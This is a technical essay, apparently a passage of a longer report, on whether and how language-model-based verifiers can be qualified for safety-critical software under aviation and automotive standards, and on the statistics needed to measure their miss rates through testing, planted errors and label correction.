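A conventional checker either meets its requirements or fails them. If it must flag every function longer than 100 lines, a modest set of tests can give good grounds for believing that it does. But any language model will sometimes fail a requirement to flag every ambiguous sentence in a specification. A realistic requirement would be a rate, such as flagging at least 80% of ambiguous sentences, and showing that a model meets it takes labelled examples and a margin of error. Qualifying a model at TQL-4 would be harder still, because that level requires a full description of what the tool does, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose language model.

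Another difficulty is determinism, meaning that a tool always gives the same output for the same input. The Forum for Aeronautical Software includes the means of ensuring determinism among the matters that a qualification plan may have to cover. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded software company Wind River, argues that AI's probabilistic results don't really fit this process. Charrier also questions whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and misses an AI tool will produce, and concludes, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop".

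Misses are the more serious worry. A company can often make a model repeatable by fixing its version, settings and hardware, but a repeatable model can still overlook the same error every time. Its verdict may also change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.

Under DO-330, a tool's qualification also lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. As Zietsman describes the rules, the applicant may reuse a qualification if the tool, its version, its requirements and its working environment stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant has to work out which parts of the old qualification still hold and renew the rest.

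This is difficult even for conventional software that changes quickly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a tool that uses formal methods to search programs for errors, notes that each release that changes what the tool can do may require a new qualification. Vendors often replace language models, and sometimes change a model without changing its name. A company that relied on a language model would have to stay on a fixed version or repeat its tests after every update.

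### Where the regulators stand

Regulators have written more about AI that helps to fly aircraft than about AI that checks software, but some of their positions are relevant to both. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says that the evidence for an AI tool should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. In its view, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on outputs without that verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk.

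This position comes from a conference paper and is not binding. It closely resembles what the Forum for Aeronautical Software wrote in 2020, although EASA applies it to AI-based tools at approved organisations generally. EASA does not specify what full verification of a verifier would involve, but according to the Forum it would mean repeating the review.

EASA's more general guidance is still developing. In 2026 it announced Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI and invited comments until August 12. The new issue extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's September paper still listed it as a proposed issue that would support future rulemaking. In November 2025, EASA had separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

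More important for verifiers, Version I of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* instructs the industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because personifying a system blurs who is responsible for it. The FAA says that AI itself is not accountable for anything, and that accountability lies with the people who design and maintain it unless the law places it elsewhere. It adds that AI malfunctions differ notably from human ones, even when the AI does a job that people used to do.

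The roadmap mainly concerns AI on board aircraft, but it also makes companies responsible for showing compliance no matter how they produce the evidence. Under that principle, a company could not have a language model accepted as its second reviewer on the grounds that apply to people. It would have to qualify the model as a tool or have someone verify its output.

Standards written for AI may eventually offer another route. *AI-based Tooling*, from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, described their status in June 2026. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE planned to publish a joint aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of the year. According to Zietsman, that standard moves from deterministic behaviour towards statistical limits on performance, which are closer to what anyone can claim about a model. ISO/IEC 22440, on AI and functional safety, was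 still a draft, but it is more relevant to verifiers because it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

The car industry's standard reaches a similar result with a different method. A company classifies each way of using a tool partly by its *tool impact*. A tool belongs to class TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one. All other tools belong to TI2, including any verifier that could miss a safety-related error.

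*Tool error detection* (TD) is the company's confidence that its process would prevent the tool from malfunctioning or catch the resulting error. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. The tool impact class and the TD class together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

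A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: evidence from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the TCL and on how dangerous a failure of the product would be.

The "tool confidence level" in ISO 26262 describes how much confidence a company needs in a tool, not how reliable the tool is. TCL1 means that the company needs little confidence, because the process around the tool would catch its mistakes. A verifier that misses 90% of errors could be at TCL1 if later steps caught nearly all of them. ISO 26262 is more flexible than the aviation rules on this point, because a company can count any later activity that would expose the error, such as a test of the finished software, without repeating the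 verifier's own review.

### NVIDIA's reviewer of software requirements

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) shows how a company can apply this classification to a language model. Di Miscio and Saracino work at NVIDIA, and their tool reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. It checks whether the requirements are correct, complete and consistent, and whether engineers have broken them down properly from higher-level ones.

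They built it because a project has thousands of documents and other products that must agree with one another, which gives tens of millions of pairs to compare. They estimate that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days.

They divide the tool's work into eight phases and examine how an error could arise in each phase and spread. Five phases are deterministic, such as receiving a request and storing the results. Two mix deterministic and probabilistic steps. One consists mainly of language model analysis, and they attribute the risks of false alarms and misses to this phase. A false alarm may lead an engineer to misread a finding and do unnecessary work. A miss leaves an error in the requirements, which may then surface late in development, when it costs more to fix and may affect safety.

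The tool cannot edit a requirement. It reports findings, and a person decides what to do about them. Di Miscio and Saracino nevertheless put it in TI2, since it could mask an error. They claim TD1 because the design reduces errors, the software detects malformed inputs and outputs, rules govern how engineers use the results, and later activities would catch any remaining errors. They therefore expect the tool to be assessed as TCL1, which requires no qualification.

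The tool must not be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Engineers may claim that they validated the requirements by human review and cite the tool's findings as additional support.

This is a sensible use of the standard, but the classification contains no evidence that the tool catches errors. Di Miscio and Saracino aim for high detection and accept more false alarms in return. They describe a reference data set with several layers of scoring, because the usual measures of text similarity can misjudge differences that matter for safety. They give no miss rate, and the TD1 rating rests mainly on the process around the tool.

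The reason for building the tool is also in some tension with the reason for trusting it. If people could never compare tens of millions of pairs, then no human review backs up the tool on most of them, and a miss would have to be caught in later work. Nobody would have examined most of those pairs without the tool, so its misses there leave the company no worse off, but only while the tool adds checks and replaces none.

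NVIDIA's longer-term plan would increase reliance on the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino want AI reviewers in place before AI begins to write the requirements too, so that the reviewers can serve as a safety net, with people overseeing both. The tool would then check work by a different author, and each engineer would probably oversee more text. NVIDIA would have to re-examine the TD1 rating before carrying it over.

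### The objection from automation bias

People tend to check a computer's output less carefully than they should, especially when it is usually right. This tendency, called automation bias, threatens the argument for TCL1. The company counts on engineers to catch what the tool misses, but a clean report from the tool may make them read less carefully. EASA warns that operators may over-trust a system's output and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

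Suppose that 100 requirements are flawed and that engineers working alone catch 60 of them. The company introduces a tool that flags some of the flawed requirements, and the engineers act on every flag. They then review the requirements that the tool passed, either as carefully as before or in a hurry, in which case they catch only 20% of the remaining flaws.

| | Tool flags 70 | Tool flags 40 |
|---|---|---|
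| Caught if engineers stay careful | 88 | 76 |
| Caught if engineers hurry | 76 | 52 |
| Caught by engineers alone | 60 | 60 |

The better tool helps even if the engineers check less carefully, but the weaker tool combined with hurried engineers catches fewer flaws than the engineers did without it. If *h* is the engineers' detection rate alone and *h′* is their rate on work that the tool has passed, the tool has to catch more than (*h* − *h′*) ÷ (1 − *h′*) of the flaws to help. With rates of 60% and 20%, the break-even point is 50%. This assumes that the flaws the tool misses are no harder for people to find than the others. If they are harder, the tool has to catch more than the formula gives.

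Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias among their risks, along with complacency caused by misses. Their defences include keeping the decision with a person, restricting the tool to review, and tuning it to raise more flags. The extra flags may not help much, because they draw attention to the flagged requirements when the danger is in the ones that passed. Engineers who keep meeting false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones.

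Automation bias is not unique to AI. A reviewer may also relax after a trusted colleague or a conventional analysis tool has checked the same work, and industry has long lived with that risk. Companies can reduce it by having engineers record their own findings before they see the tool's.

They can also measure it by having half of a group of engineers review a set of requirements with planted errors after seeing the tool's report, while the other half reviews the same set without it. The difference would show whether people still catch what the tool misses. The TD1 rating depends on the answer, but Di Miscio and Saracino report no such comparison, so their claim about the engineers remains an assumption.

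### How many errors human reviewers catch

The standards do not require companies to measure how well human reviewers perform, but researchers have done so many times. Most of these studies cover software inspections, in which people read code or documents according to a set procedure. In Stefan Wagner's survey of published results, inspections found between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. Briand and colleagues reported a higher average of 57%.

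Part of the spread comes from real differences in the material, the procedure and the readers' experience. The way researchers count defects can also matter. They know the total in an experiment with planted errors, but in an ordinary project they can count only the defects that someone eventually found. If an inspection finds 30 defects and later testing finds 20 more, the detection rate seems to be 60%. If another 25 defects remain undiscovered, the true rate is 40%. Field results are therefore likely to overstate the share of defects that reviewers find.

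Inspection studies have also found that people catch fewer defects when they read faster, so older detection rates may not hold for reviewers who have to keep up with coding agents.

These figures help explain why aviation relies on several filters. If each filter caught 30% of the errors that reached it, regardless of what earlier filters had caught, three in a row would catch about 66% of all errors. If each caught 57%, three would catch about 92%. Real filters probably do worse, because errors that escape one reviewer tend to be hard to catch. Even so, the calculation shows that several mediocre reviewers can do fairly well together, and that the share of errors caught depends heavily on how many filters remain.

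The figures also make DO-330's goal, a tool at least as dependable as the manual process, ambiguous in practice. A model-based verifier would have to catch 30% of defects to match the median inspection, but more than 90% to match the best result in Wagner's survey. A particular company's reviewers may be anywhere in the range of results, so the company cannot tell from a published average which figure applies to it.

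### Which reasons for trusting people carry over to models

Human reviewers miss a lot, so the standards must have other reasons for accepting them. Four reasons are common, and each is weaker for language models, though some rest on measurement and others only on argument.

The most familiar difference between a human reviewer and a model is accountability. A reviewer who signs off a faulty braking requirement may have to explain the decision to an investigator, and may lose a job or a licence. A model faces neither penalty. The FAA places responsibility with the people behind the system, and a company can name someone to answer for a verifier's approvals, but that person may not have looked at any of them. This difference in law and incentives is clear without measurement, but it would take an experiment to show that accountability makes human reviewers catch more errors. The inspection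 figures don't settle that question, because they don't compare accountable reviewers with others.

Two engineers with different training and habits will often overlook different things, which is part of the reason for requiring a second reader. Two runs of the same model share everything the model learned, and an author built on that model shares it too. But people's errors also overlap. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written separately by different people failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, and a company has to measure it for the particular author and verifier it uses.

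People's competence is more stable than a model's. An engineer who reviewed braking software well last year can probably do so this year, and skill usually changes gradually. A vendor, however, can replace a model overnight. Mahmud's test of hardware designs found large differences between models in their false-alarm rates. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a verifier's behaviour completely, which is the risk that DO-330's requalification rules address.

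A frozen model version doesn't get tired or speed up at the end of the day, so a company that controls the version may have a steadier verifier than any person. But when developers start using a new coding agent, the errors in their code change, and a result from last year's code may no longer apply even though the verifier is the same.

The last reason is that people can admit doubt. A human reviewer can say that a passage is beyond them and call in a specialist, whereas Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a change in that situation. So far this difference has mostly been argued rather than tested. Developers can build a model-based verifier that returns "unsure" as well as "pass" and "flag", and test whether its unsure verdicts fall on the work it would otherwise get wrong. Humans need testing too, because when an inspection finds 30% of the defects, the detection rate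 does not measure how often reviewers had doubts about the other 70% and kept quiet.

It is reasonable to demand measurements of models that companies have rarely made of people, because models are easier to test. A company can run a model on 1,000 flawed requirements overnight and repeat the run after each update. It cannot put that many in front of the same engineer every month, and an engineer who knew it was a test would probably read more carefully than usual. Training, procedure and signatures may have been the best available evidence about people, but a company can get direct evidence of what a model misses, for much less than the cost of the reviews it would replace.

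## How much testing a claim about a verifier needs

To test a model on 1,000 flawed requirements, a company first has to find or make them and check that they are flawed, which is usually the expensive part of a test. Probability theory sets the minimum number the company needs.

### What a test without misses shows

Suppose a verifier misses a share *p* of all flawed items, and someone tests it on *n* flawed items picked at random. It catches any one item with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, a high miss rate becomes hard to believe, because a verifier with a high miss rate would rarely get through the test. By convention, testers rule out every miss rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

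(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. A surgeon who has done an operation 300 times without a particular complication can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of operations, but cannot conclude that the risk is zero.

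Solving the equation exactly gives the number of flawed items a tester needs.

| Miss rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Flawed items, if the verifier misses none | Flawed items, if it misses one | Items to label if 1% of the work is flawed and the verifier misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | about 30,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 300,000 |

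The last column applies to errors that occur naturally. If only 1% of the work is flawed, someone has to label about 30,000 items to find 299 flaws. Planting errors avoids that labeling, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

The same reasoning works when the verifier misses some items. The upper limit is then the miss rate at which a test would show that many misses or fewer only 5% of the time. The company in the earlier example, whose model caught 190 of 200 planted errors, observed a miss rate of 5%, but the upper limit is about 8.3%. A tester who also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives a range from 2.4% to 9.0%, called the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The interval is very wide for small samples. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, four defects in a sample of 20 give a 90% interval from 7% to 40%.

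*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains the trade-off between exact intervals and shorter, approximate ones. An exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as its confidence level requires, whatever that rate is. An approximate interval meets that level on average but can fall short for some rates. The exact interval needs more test items, but it suits a proposer who carries the burden of proof, because the proposer shouldn't gain from the shortfall.

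In a minimum-size test, a verifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 flawed items, so the test will usually fail to show that the rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the company would need roughly 1,900 flawed items and would allow about a dozen misses.

Trying several versions of a verifier increases the testing it needs. A verifier with a miss rate of exactly 5% catches 59 out of 59 errors about 5% of the time. If a team tries 20 versions of its prompt, each with that miss rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. The team therefore has to retest the version it chooses on items it did not use to make the choice.

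### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

Showing that a verifier's miss rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many flawed items. Aviation engineers face the same problem, because some aircraft equipment must have less than one chance in a billion of failing per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such a low rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until the first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

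Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined ways around the problem, such as building several versions of a program and letting them vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. If they do not, the chance could be as high as 1%. Testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours could be failing together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

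A low miss rate is also hard to show for combined verifiers. If two verifiers each miss 1% of flaws, they both miss the same flaw 0.01% of the time if their misses are independent, but that joint rate could be as high as 1%. To show a joint rate of 0.01% directly, a tester would need about 30,000 flawed items with none missed by both.

Butler and Finelli found one partial exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a test of one input takes a tenth of a second, confirming the one-in-a-billion figure takes about 16 months. Model-based verifiers seem to fit this case, since a company may need a few hundred verdicts a day and can run thousands an hour. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, which for a verifier requires a reliable reference label for every test item.

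Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how a test should change a reasonable person's beliefs. Someone who has no prior knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. That person would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program a 50% chance of running for another billion.

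If every miss rate seems equally likely before testing, a verifier that has caught *n* flawed items in a row has a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1) of catching the next *n*. After 299 catches, the probability of catching the next 299 is 50.1%, so a company that expects 3,000 flawed changes next year should not expect a year without a miss.

Confidence in the development method doesn't close the gap, because a short test adds little to that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

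They did not rule out using computers in dangerous systems. One of their suggestions was to design the surrounding system so that its safety doesn't depend on a failure rate that nobody can prove. Guidance for the British nuclear industry, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had taken such figures for fixed limits, when the limit depends on how much testing and other evidence a project can gather. They added that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which made it more important to ask whether the program that checked the test results could be trusted.

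### Adding evidence from outside the test

One reply to these arguments is to combine testing cautiously with other evidence. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note that experts can rarely say how likely every possible failure rate is, but may be able to defend a probability that a program has no faults at all. They assign the remaining probability to the single failure rate that makes the forecast worst. That rate is neither very high, because the test would have exposed it, nor very low, because it would do little harm.

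If nothing is known about a program beforehand, a period without failure gives a 50% chance of another period of the same length without failure. With a 50% prior probability that the program is fault-free, the chance is at least 83%, and with a 90% prior probability it is at least 97%.

This works well for a small, simple program that could plausibly be free of faults, such as the core of a proof checker. It helps much less with a language model, because nobody has good reason to think its miss rate is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo sketch a version in which the program is only probably close to fault-free, but for a language model most of the evidence for that would have to come from tests.

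Assumptions that seem pessimistic can also lead to overconfidence in a verifier. Suppose a sceptic gives a verifier a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of missing 99% of all errors. A single caught error would then raise the probability that the verifier is perfect to 99%. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing*, a paper on self-driving cars, warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimism. It also says that some reliability targets are too high to verify even with prior knowledge.

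The upper limit on the miss rate is the right figure for judging whether a proposer has met a stated standard, but a comparison of costs should use the expected rate. After 299 catches in a row, the upper limit is 1%, while someone who began with no opinion should expect a miss rate of about 0.33%. A company that uses 1% to calculate costs will triple its estimate of the harm and may keep a worse process as a result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to the rule of three on these grounds and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative".

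### When test items resemble one another

These calculations all treat items as independent, but testers often collect them in batches, such as eight answers to one question or 20 bugs planted in one file. A verifier that misses one item in a batch will probably miss others, so each additional item adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

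1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of items in a batch and *r* is the correlation between the verifier's errors on two items from the same batch. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If *r* is 0, every item counts in full. If *r* is 1, a whole batch counts as one item.

Xin (2026) measured this correlation for rule-based answer checkers in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* A small language model answered each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times, and the correlation between the checker's errors on answers to the same question was 0.53. The design effect is therefore 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight answers count as about 1.7 independent ones, and 300 such verdicts count as about 64. If the verifier missed nothing, the tester could claim a miss rate below about 4.6%, not below 1%.

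The correlation of 0.53 may not hold for model-based verifiers, which Xin did not measure. Even among Xin's rule-based checks, it ranged from about zero for answers with a unit to 0.69 for answers with a square root. Xin also notes that the errors may cluster because some questions are harder than others, not because the eight answers share a format. The cause matters for repairing the checker but doesn't change the sample size, because the tester has still seen only a few questions.

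Collecting more answers to the same questions hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of answers to one question gives only as much information as about 1.9 independent answers. A tester who needs an effective sample of 299 could label 1,408 answers to 176 questions, or one answer to each of 299 questions, which is much less work.

If a verifier misses nothing in a test, the tester can't use that test to estimate how correlated its misses are. The tester can instead use a correlation figure from a similar test, count each batch as a single item, or use a conservative Bayesian method. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to build doubts about independence into the calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference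 Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

### When the reference labels are wrong

A measured miss rate also depends on how accurate the reference labels are. In Mahmud's test of hardware designs, six designs wrongly labelled as buggy accounted for half of the models' apparent misses.

Labellers can also mark flawed items as sound. Suppose that 100 code changes are flawed, and the labeller and the verifier both miss the same 20. The verifier appears to miss nothing, although its true miss rate is 20%. A proposer has good reason to look for sound items marked as flawed, because they make the verifier look worse than it is. Flaws that both the labeller and the verifier missed make it look better, so they are less likely to be found.

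Wrong labels are common. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the solutions in HumanEval are labelled incorrectly, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions. At these error rates, a claimed miss rate of 1% can't be trusted until someone has rechecked the labels.

If the labeller's own error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the totals. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the labeller's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The labeller flags a share *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f* of all items. Solving for *b* gives

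*b* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*).

For example, if a model flags 12.5% of all changes, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected base rate is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. The formula does not identify which changes are flawed.

Researchers now apply this correction to language models that act as judges. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to check add-ons for AI agents for security flaws, and the classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. In a validation set of 200, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. The corrected share is 26.5%, close to the original because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

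The labeller's error rates are estimates too, and many reports leave out that uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes it. Applied to the 200 add-ons, the paper's formula gives a margin of about five percentage points either way from the validation set alone. The paper also shows that the raw score can be too high or too low. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the raw score overstates the accuracy of a model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of a model that is right more often than that.

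In one case, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 around the corrected accuracy. That case is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. If the same judge had accepted half of the answers, 200 labels would have given an interval about 0.21 wide.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the average of a model's verdicts on many items and adjusts it by the average gap between verdicts and human labels on a small sample. Lee and colleagues found that the resulting estimate can be biased when the sample contains a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the model's error rates are the same in the sample and the test set.

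The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor because it divides by *d* − *f*, the Youden index. If the index is 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the result by 1.3 points, but if it is 0.1, the result moves by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small values of the index. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the judge flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could have recovered those defects from its output.

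Even a usable correction may leave little evidence of a difference. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer rated one condition 11.3 percentage points higher than another, which would have looked like a clear result. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

A company could use the same formula to estimate how many flaws remain in work that its verifier has passed. It would then have to measure the labeller's error rates on passed work, because the flaws that remain there tend to be harder to find.

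### Letting the verifier decline to judge

A verifier that can answer "unsure" may pass the items it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Tan describes the two quantities that matter here. Coverage is the share of items the verifier decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. If the verifier can only pass an item or refer it to a person, selective risk is the share of passed items that are flawed.

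To set up such a system, a company has the verifier give each item a confidence score. It then labels a separate set of items by other means and looks for a score above which few enough items are flawed. Suppose the company labels 1,000 items and wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of accepted items are flawed. With a strict threshold, the verifier accepts 300 items, none of them flawed, and the upper limit on the flaw rate is just under 1%. With a looser threshold, it accepts 600 items, six of them flawed. The observed rate is 1%, but the upper limit is just under 2%. Unless the company can tolerate a 2% limit, it has to use the strict threshold and send 70% of its work to people.

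If the company tries ten thresholds and picks the best, it has ten chances to get a good result by luck. A simple remedy is to allow each threshold a tenth of the 5% error. The limit for 300 accepted items without a flaw then rises from 1% to about 1.75%, and the company needs 528 flawless items to bring it back to 1%.

Xin sorted answers by form, such as fractions or square roots, and sent each form to the checker that did best on it. The combination was 97.1% accurate on the 55.6% of answers it covered. But Xin chose the checkers and measured their accuracy on the same labelled answers, so the accuracy figure is probably too high, and Xin recommends repeating the test on separate data. Accuracy is also hard to compare between checkers that cover different shares of the answers. One simple numeric checker was 98.2% accurate but covered only 30.9% of the answers.

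Testing calibration takes much less work than measuring a miss rate, because 299 accepted items without a flaw are enough for a 1% limit, and no one has to find 299 flaws. But the result depends partly on how often the author makes mistakes. If only 0.2% of the work is flawed, a verifier that accepts everything has a 55% chance of passing the same test. Calibration can therefore support a decision to use the accepted work, but it doesn't show that the verifier catches errors.

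The guarantee also assumes that future items come from the same population as the calibration items. This assumption can fail as soon as a different model writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A threshold calibrated on the weaker model's answers would not be valid for the stronger model's, and neither would a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the old error rates.

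The verifier's configuration has to stay fixed as well. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers. A model-based verifier's configuration includes its model version, prompt and threshold.

The third assumption is that the labels are right, and mistakes in them matter especially when the calibration set is small. If the labeller missed one flaw among the 300 accepted items, the correct upper limit is about 1.6%, not 1%.

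## Experiments with planted errors

A tester who plants errors doesn't have to label thousands of items to find enough flaws, because whoever inserts a flaw knows where it is. In 2024 OpenAI trained and tested a model that criticised code on bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. Researchers have since planted errors in scientific papers, tables of results, hardware designs and large open-source programs.

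### How the experiment works

Suppose a company wants to know how often a model misses bugs in code changes. It collects 400 changes that have run for a year without trouble and picks 200 of them at random. An engineer inserts one bug into each of the 200 and confirms that it changes what the program does. The other 200 stay unchanged as controls. The company removes anything that would give the answer away, such as file names and comments, shuffles the changes, and shows them to the model one at a time. The share of altered changes the model flags estimates its detection rate, and the share of controls it flags estimates its false-alarm rate.

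Experiments with planted errors also need correct items as controls, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every error. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested a language model on diagrams that represent arguments. The model found nearly all the planted defects, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and its verdict changed between identical requests on about 6% of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

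The original work may contain errors before any are planted. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted vulnerabilities in code from GitHub and assumed that the original code had none, so a correct report of a bug that was already there counts as a false alarm.

Inserting one defect can also create a second. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an answer key that listed too few defects and so penalised correct findings. The researchers then built new tasks with zero, one or two defects, and kept a task only if separately written rules found exactly the listed defects. In tasks with two defects, the models reported exactly one of them in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most 33%. A detection rate measured on items with one defect may therefore not hold for work with several.

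The company also has to decide what counts as a catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores the same replies under three rules. The loosest accepts any complaint about the flawed item, the next requires the reply to name the altered passage, and the strictest also requires the right reason. A reviewer that complains a lot will score well under the loosest rule, so the company should choose its rule before it sees the results.

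Repeating a test on the same items adds little evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several AI code-review setups three times each on eight cases. One setup found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units instead, the figure rose to about 6%, so the study no longer claimed a difference.

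### Where the flaws come from

People can write the flaws by hand. Engineers made 17 of the 114 buggy hardware designs in Mahmud's test by inserting faults into correct designs. An easy way to plant a provable error in a document is to create a contradiction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of changing "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" in one part of a paper while the results still report 2.25×.

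Mutation creates flaws automatically by applying a small fixed change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The altered version is called a mutant. Testers have long used mutants to grade test suites, since a good suite should fail on a faulty program. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out that mutants made by rules have another advantage, because their flaws don't depend on any model under test.

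Some mutants contain no error. Replacing "x > 0" with "0 < x" changes the text but not the behaviour, so a reviewer who passes this "equivalent" mutant is right but is scored as having missed an error. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) warns that equivalent mutants can seriously bias the results. Mutants can also fall in places where programmers rarely make mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work in which mutants tied to a particular code change correlated more strongly with real bugs than mutants chosen at random.

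Language models can write more varied flaws than rule-based tools can. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang and Chen, 2024) compared model-written and rule-based mutants on 851 real Java bugs. The model-written mutants had a detection rate of 76% for the real bugs, against 44% for the rule-based ones. But more of the model-written mutants failed to compile, duplicated one another or were equivalent to the original code.

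Two sets of tests can confirm that a model-written flaw is both real and subtle. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) prompts a model to write a bug that passes a basic set of tests, then runs a much stronger set to check whether the program is wrong. However, a model can plant only the kinds of flaws it can generate, so if the same model is the verifier, the test may leave out the errors that model would miss.

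### A fixed rule against two model judges

He, Liu and Chen (2026) compared a conventional program with model-based verifiers on the same evidence in *From Prose to Properties*. Their program, ARATest, checks claims in scientific papers against the papers' own tables. An AI agent first writes down which numbers a claim compares and what relation must hold between them, and fixed code then makes the comparison.

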